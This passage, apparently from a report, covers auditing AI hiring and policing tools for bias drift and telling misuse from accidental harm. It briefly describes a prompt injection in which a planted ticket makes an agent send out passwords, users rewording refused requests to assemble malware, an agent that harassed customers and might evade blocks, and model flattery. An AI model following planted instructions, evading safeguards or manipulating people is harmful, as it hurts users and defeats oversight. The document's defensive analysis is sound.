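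*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions by using Baltimore's crime records. Over 300 simulated days, it compared PredPol, a predictive policing method, with the older practice of sending officers to recent hot spots. Each day's patrols determined which crimes the police detected, and those crimes fed into the next day's plan. Both approaches developed feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest average difference in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings tested.

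Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol nevertheless amplified bias faster, which could make it worse in the long run. But when bias is measured by the difference in police share, it grew fastest in most settings under a hot-spot method that used one month of records. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier work on other cities had suggested. A monitor that checked only for harm to the expected group could have missed this.

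People can be part of a loop too. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people to look briefly at sets of 12 faces and say whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI model trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they interacted with the model. They then judged more sets, and after each answer they saw the model's answer and could change their own. By the last block of trials, they answered "more sad" 61% of the time before seeing the model's answer to each set.

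When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow. The difference seems to come partly from how a model handles noisy data. When the labels were accurate but leaned 3% towards "sad", the model reproduced the 3% lean. It answered "sad" every time when the labels were random with the same lean, because the lean was the only pattern that could improve its predictions. Hiring decisions may be at particular risk because they are also noisy, with two recruiters often disagreeing about the same applicant.

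This experiment is a reason to be careful with human review, although it measured bias away from the truth rather than a disparity between groups, and judging faces for half a second is very different from judging a career. Recruiters who have used a skewed tool for months may have picked up some of its bias. If so, their agreement with the tool is weak evidence that it is right. Their decisions from before they used the tool are a better baseline.

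### Matched-pair audits of hiring models

Selection rates alone cannot distinguish a tool's bias from real differences between applicants. In a matched-pair audit, auditors send the system two inputs that differ only in a group attribute and compare the results, so other differences between applicants cannot explain a gap. Researchers have long tested employers this way, by sending out identical applications under different names.

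In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real American job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

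Only pairs with different answers can show a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of 24,024 pairs. In the remaining 1,396, it chose the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Across all the pairs, the difference of 510 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If the model had no preference, a split this uneven would be practically impossible. For comparison, an earlier field experiment with large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

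None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to three points, and four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes after 2023 in how companies train their models explain the reversal. This is plausible, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model.

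Bias in salary estimates can differ from bias in interview decisions, so an employer that audits only interview decisions would miss it. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 2.8%, whether it was playing an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But the versions also differed in wording, with words such as "technical" in the male versions and "understanding" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues used the same wording for both on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one playing the expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

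An audit can also miss bias if its test cases are too clear-cut. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared how 11 models ranked the urgency of paired emergency calls. In six scenarios involving violence in progress, such as a stabbing, changing the person's religion, gender or race made almost no difference. All the measurable bias was in the other nine scenarios, where the threat was less clear. A hiring audit that used only outstanding and clearly unqualified candidates could miss bias in the same way, so it should include plenty of borderline ones.

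A matched-pair audit measures disparity, and it can establish amplification only if the disparity in the model's training data is also known. Because the audit tests invented people, a tool can pass it and still disadvantage real women through something the audit held constant, such as a penalty for career breaks. Matched pairs can therefore supplement counts of real decisions but not replace them.

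### An audit can go out of date

Employers often rent models that the provider can change at any time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how such changes affect an audit. Models from five providers read a start-up pitch in which only the founder's name and university varied, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

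Of the four models from the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Its pattern of bias had changed, although the prompts and the model's name, which included a version date, were exactly the same. The bonus for founders from elite universities, for example, fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. If nothing had changed, differences as large as those Facchini measured across the nine effects would have had a probability of about 0.5%. A repeat five weeks after the second round detected no further change, which makes random variation a less likely explanation.

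The evidence is weaker for any particular effect. None of the nine changes was clear on its own once Facchini allowed for testing several at once and for the small sample of 36 founder names. The 2025 records also lack the provider's confirmation of which model answered. Facchini therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed something around it, such as a filter, but either change could make an employer's audit from last year out of date.

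Replacing a retired model can also reduce bias on one measure while increasing it on another. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities seven percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor narrowed the gap in amounts to about €9,000 but widened the gap in funding rates to 33 points, so an auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

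The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the baseline test. A degree is not a protected characteristic and an investor may reasonably value it, so Facchini uses the preference to study how long a measurement stays valid and does not call it unfair. But if many models share a preference, an applicant rejected by one employer's tool may face the same preference at the next employer. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring.

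Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and recording which version produced each answer. An employer can also rerun a small set of matched pairs every week, as long as it allows for the model possibly answering the same question differently each time. In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) address this variation in a monitor that asks models what a fresh news story means for people of 42 different identities. Where they have repeated answers for the same identity, they measure how much those vary and subtract that from the variation between identities. They treat a high score as a reason for a person to read the answers, because some differences are appropriate, such as when a change in pensions affects a student and a retired person differently.

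### The CUSUM chart

Regular measurements raise the question of when a gap has widened enough to act on. If an employer waits for one very bad month, it may miss a small lean that lasts for years. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + gap − baseline − slack)

S(t) is the running score after period t and starts at zero. The baseline is the previously normal gap, and the slack is a small allowance for fluctuations. A gap above the baseline plus the slack raises the score, and a smaller gap lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a chosen limit.

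With a baseline of 0.02, a slack of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05, a gap that jumps to 0.05 and stays there adds 0.02 to the score each period. The score rises to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.06, and the alarm goes off in the third period. If the gap settles at 0.03 instead, the score doesn't change, so the slack also determines which disparities the employer tolerates.

The same settings can follow the hiring tool from January to June, if its gap widens by one point a month.

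| Month | Gap | Added to the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |
| February | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| March | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| April | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| May | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| June | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06, alarm |

The chart raises an alarm in June, when the selection-rate ratio is exactly 0.80 and a rule that triggers only below 0.8 would not yet have raised one. Without the floor at zero, the good results of January and February would have lowered the June score to only 0.03.

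### Delay and false alarms

A lower limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The figures in the next table are for 1,000 men and 1,000 women applying each month, with the same baseline and slack as before. The last column gives the approximate average wait for a false alarm if the true gap stays at 0.02.

| Limit | Alarm after the gap jumps to 0.05 | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
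| 0.03 | 2nd month | 20 months |
| 0.05 | 3rd month | 5 years |
| 0.10 | 6th month | 70 years |

The right limit depends on how much harm each mistake does. A skewed tool left in use for three extra months could affect thousands of applicants, while a false alarm may take up a few days of an analyst's time. But a company that monitors 50 tools, each with a false alarm every five years, will get almost one a month, and its staff may stop taking them seriously.

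The number of applicants matters even more. With 100 men and 100 women a month, the middle setting would produce a false alarm about every five months. A small employer can use a higher limit or combine several months of data, but either choice delays detection further.

Regular cycles can also set off an alarm. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays gaps between groups as decisions come in, and applies it to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025. Automated systems handled over 90% of the English and Italian cases throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because German-speaking moderators were off work. On a daily chart, the gap between German and English would widen on weekdays and narrow at weekends. Comparing each day with the same day in earlier weeks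 would avoid mistaking this weekly cycle for drift.

Narla tested a CUSUM chart on 21 combinations of a model and a field, such as lending or education, after applying a fairness correction to each model. The chart added up the amount by which the disparity exceeded 0.11 and raised an alarm when the total passed 0.1. Narla then simulated a gradual shift that took each model 60% of the way back to its original disparity.

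| Result | Combinations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm within two steps of launch | 9 | The correction had never brought the gap below 0.1 |
| Alarm seven or eight steps into the shift | 5 | The gap had been small and then grew |
| No alarm | 7 | The gap stayed small or exceeded the threshold too briefly |

The nine immediate alarms may be the most useful result, because they identify models that someone had tried to fix and then launched with a large gap still in place. Very small groups distorted some of these gaps, and when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap for one of the nine models fell below 0.1. The five later detections are weaker evidence than they look, since all of them come from the same set of law school records. In one of the seven silent cases, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay high long enough to trigger an alarm. Narla invented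 the shift and fixed its size in advance, so the test shows how the chart behaves but does not estimate how often real systems drift.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the amount of data is chosen in advance and tested once. An employer that runs a separate test on each month's figures, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% risk of at least one false alarm in a year. If it instead retests all the data so far as it accumulates, and stops at the first significant result, it will eventually get one even from a perfectly fair tool.

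Sequential tests avoid this problem. One version works on matched pairs and starts with a score of 1. Whenever the model gives the two candidates different answers, the analyst multiplies the score by 1.2 if the White name got the "yes" and by 0.8 if the Black name did. If the model has no preference, both results are equally likely. The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This limit holds no matter how often the analyst checks the score, so they can stop as soon as it reaches 20.

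At the rates that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score would typically reach 20 after fewer than 60 disagreements, which would take about 1,000 pairs, compared with 24,024 in the full audit. A model with a weaker lean would need many more pairs. This version of the score looks for a lean in only one direction. To watch for both, an analyst can run two scores and raise the limit for each to 40.

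This test is best for checking whether a tool has been skewed since launch. If the tool is fair for a year, the score will usually fall close to zero, and a skew that begins later will take a long time to raise it again. A CUSUM chart reacts faster to a late change because its score can't fall below a floor, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. An organisation with enough data can use both.

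### Late outcomes and missing records

An employer can calculate its selection rates immediately, but error rates depend on what happens after the decisions. One example from Baumeister and colleagues uses records from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and counts new offences over two years. Monitoring this error rate can reveal problems only in decisions made at least two years ago. If the tool became skewed today, a chart that needed three monthly readings to raise an alarm would do so in about 27 months.

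Some outcomes are never observed. For example, an employer learns how well the people it hired perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot count the good applicants it turned away. Analysts can instead monitor measures that are available sooner, such as selection rates, results for matched pairs and how often staff override the tool. Each of these could change for harmless reasons, so a change justifies a closer look but does not prove that errors have increased.

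A harder obstacle is missing data on group membership, without which nobody can calculate the gaps. Employers can ask applicants to volunteer their gender or ethnicity, though those who answer may differ from those who don't. Employers can also guess from names, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, equal numbers apply, and the guesses are wrong for a quarter of each group. The apparent rates are then 28.5% and 25.5%, so a six-point gap looks like three. If its baseline came from accurate records, the CUSUM chart described above would never raise an alarm over this apparent gap.

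Guesses are also worse for some groups than for others. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group each résumé was meant to suggest. The models correctly identified almost all of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American ones and 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the tester decides which name goes on each application and needs no personal data about real applicants.

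Even complete records cannot establish why a gap has widened, including whether someone has disguised deliberate discrimination as an error.

### The complaints in Arkansas

People affected by a system may notice a problem before monitoring detects it. In the Arkansas home care case that Hoffmann describes, the state agency failed to use recipients' complaints as a warning before a lawsuit exposed the error. The fault lay in how the program handled certain medical conditions, not in a disparity it had learned, so this was not strictly bias amplification. But the error affected particular groups, and monitoring by group could have detected it.

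The agency could have sorted the complaints by medical condition and charted the number per 1,000 recipients in each group. A rise would have been a good reason to recalculate some cases by hand, though it would not have proved an error, since people also object to cuts that follow the rules. With 19% of allocations wrong, a random sample of ten would have had an 88% chance of revealing at least one error, provided that the person checking worked out the hours independently instead of judging whether the program's result looked plausible.

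Complaints work as a warning only when people can tell that something has changed. The recipients in Arkansas knew how many hours of care they used to get. But a woman whom the hiring tool rejects in June does not know how many men it selected or what her chances would have been in January. She may have no reason to complain, so the employer would have to find the disparity in its own figures.

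## Deciding whether a signal shows misuse or unintended harm

An employer that finds a disparity in its hiring figures still has to work out whether a fault or deliberate misuse caused it, and so does a provider that notices a run of odd emails. One trace is rarely enough to tell, so analysts combine several. Probability theory gives a rule for how much each trace should change their minds.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

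The odds of misuse are the probability that it is happening divided by the probability that it is not. Before seeing any signal, the analyst takes the odds from the base rate. Each signal then multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if there is misuse than if there is none:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each signal

Suppose phishers run 100 of a provider's million accounts. The prior odds that an account belongs to a phisher are about 1 to 10,000. A detector flags 95% of the phishers' accounts and 1% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 95. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 95 to 10,000, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to phishers.

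Investigators then check whether security firms have linked a user's registration address to phishing messages. Suppose such a link exists for half of phishers and one in 2,000 innocent users, perhaps because criminals once hijacked the innocent users' mailboxes. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, and a flagged account with such an address has about a 90% chance of belonging to a phisher.

| Accounts | Phishers | Innocent users | Share who are phishers |
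|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, with a linked address, if the signals are independent | 48 | 5 | 90% |
| Flagged, with a linked address, if the signals overlap completely among innocent users | 48 | 500 | 9% |

The last row shows how multiplying the ratios can go wrong. It is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that an innocent user with a linked address is no more likely than any other innocent user to set off the detector (and likewise for phishers). But the security firms may have compiled their list by looking for the same features as the detector, such as bulk emails about invoices. In the worst case, all 500 innocent users with a linked address are among the 9,999 whom the detector flagged. The address check then has a likelihood ratio of only 10, and an analyst who still used 1,000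 would be 90% sure that a user with both signals was a phisher, even though most such users are innocent.

Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, use this kind of calculation at Meta to find hijacked advertising accounts. Their method, Naive Bayes, multiplies the ratios as if all the signals were independent. Some signals are combinations of others, so the resulting probability is not reliable in itself. Palma and colleagues choose the cut-off for a verdict by trying different values on labelled cases. They also add one to every count when they estimate the ratios. Otherwise, a signal that had never appeared in a hijacked account would count as proof that an account was safe, even though the signal might be missing only because they had seen just a few dozen hijacked accounts.

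A likelihood ratio compares two specific explanations. The phishing example compares a phisher with an innocent user, but an analyst who already knows that harm is occurring has to compare misuse with a fault. A signal that was useful for detecting harm may be useless for telling these two apart. For example, a six-point gap in selection rates is good evidence that something has changed, but it does little to distinguish drift from deliberate discrimination because either could produce it.

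A security monitor for AI agents at Uber detected many accidents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false and another 17% to be accurate but not malicious, mainly because the company's own security testers had triggered them. The remaining 34% were true alerts. The most common of these was for an exposed password or key, and the hundreds of exposures the monitor found were inadvertent.

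### Signals that separate the two kinds

The most useful signals are common in cases of misuse and rare in cases of unintended harm, or the reverse. The signals in the next table suggest misuse, although each can have an innocent cause.

| Signal of misuse | Why it points to misuse | Innocent exception |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | People hide a purpose that others would stop | A security tester imitates an attacker with the company's permission |
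| Rewording after a refusal | The user still wants what the model refused | A user explains a legitimate purpose that the model misread |
| Choice of targets | The targets share something that an attacker would want | A sales team writes to everyone in one industry |
| Linked accounts | One operator is posing as several people | An agency manages accounts for several clients |
| Gain to the actor | The harm pays somebody who could have caused it | A company profits from software whose side effects it did not foresee |
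| Adaptation to countermeasures | Somebody is watching the defences and responding | A newsletter editor rewrites an issue that a spam filter blocked |

The signals in the following table favour unintended harm, but each has an exception in which someone is to blame.

| Signal of unintended harm | Why it points to a fault | Guilty exception |
|---|---|---|
| The same error across unrelated users | The users have only the system in common | Someone has tampered with the system that they all use |
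| Onset at a model update or data change | The change explains the timing | An insider put a harmful rule into the update |
| No beneficiary | Nobody had a reason to cause the harm | The motive is spite, or a payment that the analyst cannot see |
| Persistence when nobody is trying | The harm continues without anyone's effort | A planted instruction keeps working after its author has left |

How strongly each of these signals points to misuse depends on the group of people it appears in. For example, a hidden location is weaker evidence of misuse among journalists in a dictatorship than among people who claim to be from the customer's local bank.

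A reworded request is more suspicious when the user keeps seeking the same capability without giving a reason. OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer who, like the phishing groups, got around refusals by requesting harmless-looking pieces, and who kept improving the same code across conversations and a small number of accounts. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studies users with innocent purposes whose requests look dangerous. Its simulated users rephrase and push back too, but some also justify the request or move to a related topic that fits their purpose. A stated reason is still only weak evidence of innocence, because anyone can invent one.

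A careless mistake can look like deliberate concealment. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examines detectors that screen "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. It concludes that an inaccurate or missing declaration in a skill does not by itself establish malice. Some of the detectors' other false alarms came from security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit but that the skill's author may have overlooked.

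The fact that an actor gained is weak evidence of misuse on its own, because nearly every company hopes to profit from the software it installs. It is stronger evidence when the party that gains also controls the part of the system that went wrong. For example, Hoffmann cites allegations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own products.

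It is often easier to establish when a harm began than to establish a motive. In Arkansas, many home care recipients had their hours cut sharply when the state introduced its algorithm, although their health and needs had not changed since the year before. This was good evidence against the algorithm before anyone had inspected it.

Timing can mislead about intent, however. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the company's explanation that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This looked like a fault by the table's criteria, because unrelated users saw the same error and it began with a change to the system. But somebody had written the instruction on purpose, even if they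 did not expect it to affect conversations about other things.

People outside a company can also make its system look biased. Hoffmann describes trolls who mass-reported TikTok posts by creators from minority groups, knowing that the platform sometimes removes a post automatically after enough reports. An analyst who compared removal rates would have found a disparity between groups and might have blamed the moderation software. The reports, their timing, and the accounts that sent them would have been better evidence of misuse.

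### How well people and models infer intent

Analysts often have to judge intent from a conversation alone. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested this on 1,275 prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier to label. Annotators described in one sentence what the user wanted and decided whether the prompt was harmful. When several people judged the same prompt, their agreement on harmfulness had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a lower figure, 0.453, for annotators who interpreted both harm and unstated intent in the work of AI agents that operate computers.

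Models have similar trouble. Ferrao and colleagues tested how well several models detect harmful requests, using five public tests and a score called F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are right. The best general-purpose model they tested, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.815, the score a model would get if it caught 81.5% of harmful requests and 81.5% of its flags were right. Newer models may do better.

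Ferrao and colleagues also trained a small model to state the user's aim before giving a verdict. The model scored 0.818 when rewarded only for a correct verdict and 0.836 when also rewarded for describing the aim correctly. The gain is small, but it is evidence that intent helps a classifier recognise harm. A simpler version of the model erred on the difficult prompts mostly by labelling harmful requests safe, often because it treated the user's cover story as true.

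These studies share a weakness. Annotators can judge only the text, so they can agree with each other and still misunderstand the writer, for example by believing the same lie.

Palma and colleagues had more evidence, including payments, web domains and each account's history. Meta needs to distinguish hijacked accounts from abusive ones, whose rightful owners break the rules themselves, because it helps owners recover hijacked accounts but penalises the owners of abusive ones. The fraudulent advertisements can look the same in both cases. Palma and colleagues tested several ways of making this distinction on 397 difficult accounts and compared the results with the verdicts of Meta's experts.

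| Who or what decides | Hijacked accounts found | "Hijacked" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human reviewers | 52% | 51% |
| An AI agent | 92% | 25% |
| Rules and Naive Bayes applied to the agent's evidence | 66% | 45% |

The reviewers agreed with the experts on 84% of the accounts. Only about 15% of the accounts were hijacked, so answering "not hijacked" every time would have produced about 85% agreement. The AI agent gathered evidence well but weighed it poorly. Of its 138 false alarms, 109 involved a business that had changed the content, language or target country of its advertisements, and only ten involved a suspected abusive owner. Palma and colleagues call confusion between abusive and hijacked accounts the most frequent error. Their counts do not support this, although they sorted the errors automatically and may have put some abusive owners in other categories.

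Verdicts also tend to be less reliable early in an attack. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers graded 1,088 alerts and found 80.1% of them correct. They found 72.9% correct for the first stage, when an attacker is getting in, and 81.0% correct after the break-in. An early alert often rests on a single unusual sign-in, which could easily be innocent.

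Detectors can also flag innocent conversations that resemble scams. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a detector on 76 such conversations, and it flagged five, or 6.6%, compared with 2.7% of ordinary conversations. With only 76 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The detector's main weakness was conversations that continued after a message to a wrong number, which is also a common way to begin a romance scam.

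People also tend to see more intent in a bad outcome than in a good one. In *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2025), 172 people read about characters whose actions had side effects that they foresaw but did not aim for. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated harmful side effects as more intentional (5.23) than beneficial ones (2.82). Participants who took longer to answer gave harmful side effects lower ratings, though this does not prove that slowing down would correct anyone's judgement. An analyst who has just seen how many women a tool rejected could likewise infer from the bad result that someone intended it.

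Language models may attribute malice less often than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. When asked why the employee acted that way, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B did so in at most 1% of its answers, but that share rose to between 55% and 93% when Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge.

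The employee is invented and has no real motive, so these figures do not show whether people or the model judged better. They suggest two risks in using a model to review suspicious records. The first is that it may miss malice when nobody has stated a motive. Pressing it for a franker opinion would probably not help. In a similar story, Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with measurements of its internal state and found no sign that it was holding back suspicion. The second risk is that the model may accept a motive too readily when an analyst includes one in the prompt. Giving it the records without a theory about who is guilty should reduce this risk.

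### Tests that go beyond watching

Since intent is so hard to read from a record, an analyst can often learn more by changing something and seeing what happens.

One test is to replay the same input from an account with no history or saved preferences. If the harmful output appears again, the cause is in the input or the system. If it doesn't, the original account's history or settings may be the cause. One replay is not enough, because a model's answers vary. If a fault appears in 20% of answers, ten replays have an 11% chance of missing it, and it takes 21 to bring that chance below 1%.

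Replays can also clear a user of suspicion. Li and colleagues re-created an attack in which a malicious email generates a ticket containing hidden instructions in a company's task tracker. When an employee's AI agent opens the ticket, it follows those instructions and sends out passwords. The agent's actions alone would make the employee look like a thief. But replaying the ticket from a clean account would produce the same theft, and replaying the employee's request without the ticket would cause no harm, so the attacker is whoever wrote the email.

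This only works if somebody has kept the inputs, including whatever the agent read during the task. Palma and colleagues could not rerun their agent fairly, because the accounts it examined had since changed and they had not saved its raw search results. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request.

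An analyst can also restore the old version of the model and run both versions on the same saved inputs. If the harm appears only with the new version, the update introduced it. This comparison does not identify which part of the update was at fault, and several changes may have combined to cause the harm, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o's flattery. It also does not show whether the harm was intended, because restoring the old version would remove either an insider's secret rule or an honest mistake.

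An analyst can identify what triggers the behaviour by varying one attribute at a time, as in a matched-pair audit. If a hiring tool treats "Anna" and "Adam" alike but rejects both when their applications mention a two-year career break, the break is the trigger. This rule excludes many mothers even though it doesn't refer to gender.

The most direct test of intent is to block the behaviour and see whether it adapts. A determined fraudster may open a new account and find softer wording within hours, which a faulty program does not do. But innocent users also try again after a refusal, and an AI agent with a badly chosen goal can look for a way around an obstacle even though nobody meant any harm. For example, the company's agent that harassed customers to stop them from cancelling might well have switched to text messages if someone had blocked its emails. Blocking also alerts an attacker,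 so investigators should save the records first.

Sometimes the simplest test is to question the agent about its intentions. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) studies a moderator that questions suspicious AI agents on a social network to uncover concealed aims. In one set of test conversations, an agent poses as a recruiter, journalist or funding officer to extract confidential information. In the innocent versions, the agent has the same role but no malicious goal. Answers are most useful when the moderator can check them. For example, a supposed conference organiser can easily claim good intentions but will find it harder to name a venue that confirms the booking.

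### A hiring tool with three possible causes

By June the hiring tool is selecting 30% of men and 24% of women, and the gap has widened by about one point a month. Suppose the tool consists of a model, which the employer retrains each month on recent decisions, and a page of settings that describes the applicants the employer wants. At least three explanations fit these figures:

- Drift: monthly retraining has exaggerated a small lean that was already in the data.
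- Poisoned data: somebody has added false records to the training data so that the model marks women down.
- A hidden instruction: somebody at the employer has written a rule into the settings that excludes women, either directly or through something like career breaks.

Drift is the more likely explanation, but the signals do not prove it. The gap grew slowly, as it would in a feedback loop, whereas a new rule would normally take effect at once. But the gap could also have grown slowly if false records arrived a few at a time, or if the employer applied a rule to one type of vacancy after another. The same disparity across unrelated vacancies suggests a fault in the model, but a rule in shared settings would also affect them all. No one obviously benefits, except perhaps someone who wanted to avoid paying for maternity leave.

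The employer should first check whether the tool has changed. If matched pairs of applications get equal treatment, the applicants may have changed instead. For example, a new advertisement might have attracted many women without a required qualification. The pairs should also vary career breaks and part-time work.

If the tool does treat women worse, the following tests distinguish between the three explanations. The table shows the result to expect from each test if only one explanation is true.

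| Test | Drift | Poisoned data | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run June's model with the default settings | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap disappears |
| Run January's model with June's settings | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | Gap stays |
| Retrain June's model without the suspect records | Gap mostly stays | Gap disappears | Gap stays |
| Correct the cause and keep watching | Gap may slowly return | New false records may arrive | Somebody may restore the rule |

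Suppose the employer saves 1,000 applications from women and runs June's model on them twice. The model selects 240 (24%) with the current settings and 290 (29%) with the default ones, while the selection rate for men stays at 30%. If the tool gives consistent answers, the settings must account for the difference, because the applications and the model are the same in both runs.

The rule for combining signals shows how much this result should change the view of an analyst who first suspected drift. Suppose drift is 20 times as common as a hidden instruction. Suppose also that the gap disappears under the default settings 95% of the time if an instruction caused it, and 2% of the time, through some error in the test, if drift caused it. The likelihood ratio is then 47.5, which turns odds of 1 to 20 into about 2.4 to 1, or a 70% chance of an instruction. If the gap also remains when January's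 model runs with June's settings, and that result is 18 times as likely under an instruction as under drift, the chance rises to about 98%.

However, the two results may not be independent, because both tests would be misleading if the analyst had the wrong copy of the settings. Reading the settings and checking who changed them, and when, would be better than running a third test on the same copy.

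Misuse and unintended harm can both contribute to the same signal. For example, a hidden instruction might make the hiring tool reject more women, and the employer might then retrain the model on those decisions. If the model learned to favor men from them, removing the instruction would close only part of the gap in rejection rates. An analyst who saw the remaining gap might wrongly conclude that the instruction had never mattered.

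An instruction to "prefer applicants with no gaps in employment" does not prove that anyone wanted to exclude women, because a manager might have written it without considering who takes career breaks. The manager's later actions would be better evidence. If the manager had seen the figures for men and women and restored the instruction after a colleague deleted it, carelessness would no longer be a plausible explanation.

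This investigation assumes that the employer wants to know the answer. If the employer is the suspect, it controls the settings, the training data and the records of who changed them. A regulator would then need copies from someone else, such as the company that supplied the tool, and a rejected applicant could not run any of these tests.

### Whether monitors should ask about intent

Some researchers and developers think an AI system should focus on the harm its output could do. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) takes this approach to training. The model gives as much help as it safely can, instead of deciding whether a user is good or bad and then complying or refusing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for code to get back into their own account, but the same code could be used to break into someone else's. If the model can explain the official recovery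 process and leave out the code, it does not have to know whose account it is.

The case for this approach is strong when intent is unclear. Annotators often disagree about what a user wants, and a dishonest user will claim a good purpose. Output is also easier to inspect than intent. The approach also suits the hiring tool, because the women it wrongly rejects lose the same jobs whether the cause is drift or a manager's rule. The four-fifths rule likewise compares only selection rates.

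Hoffmann argues that the remedy depends on who meant to do harm. Security measures can reduce misuse and attacks, but they don't prevent harm from a system that works properly in an unsuitable setting. Performance tests can catch failures but will not stop a developer who builds a harmful system on purpose. When the intended harm is unacceptable, as with "nudify" apps, a ban on developing the system can help. When a system makes unintended mistakes, the people affected need a way to challenge its decisions. Hoffmann accepts that intent is a spectrum but still sorts harms by intent because doing so identifies whose behaviour has to change.

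Judging output alone also fails when the output itself is harmless, like the phishers' polite conference invitations. A safeguard strict enough to prevent phishing emails will probably block many ordinary emails too, a problem Hoffmann calls the misuse-use trade-off, because the model lacks the context to tell them apart.

Even OpenAI's approach still considers intent. Its paper grades the user's intent as benign, unclear or malicious when evaluating a model's answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) goes further by testing whether a model adjusts the amount and kind of help it gives when the task stays roughly the same but its apparent purpose changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious.

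Separating the immediate response from the lasting remedy reduces the disagreement. A company can often limit harm without knowing its cause. Meta can pause fraudulent advertisements whether an account's owner or a hijacker placed them, and an employer can quickly suspend a skewed hiring tool. The lasting remedy does depend on intent. Meta must decide whether to help the owner or penalise them, and the employer must decide whether to retrain a model or discipline a manager. Phishing is an exception because even the immediate response requires some judgement about the sender's purpose.

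### What each mistake costs

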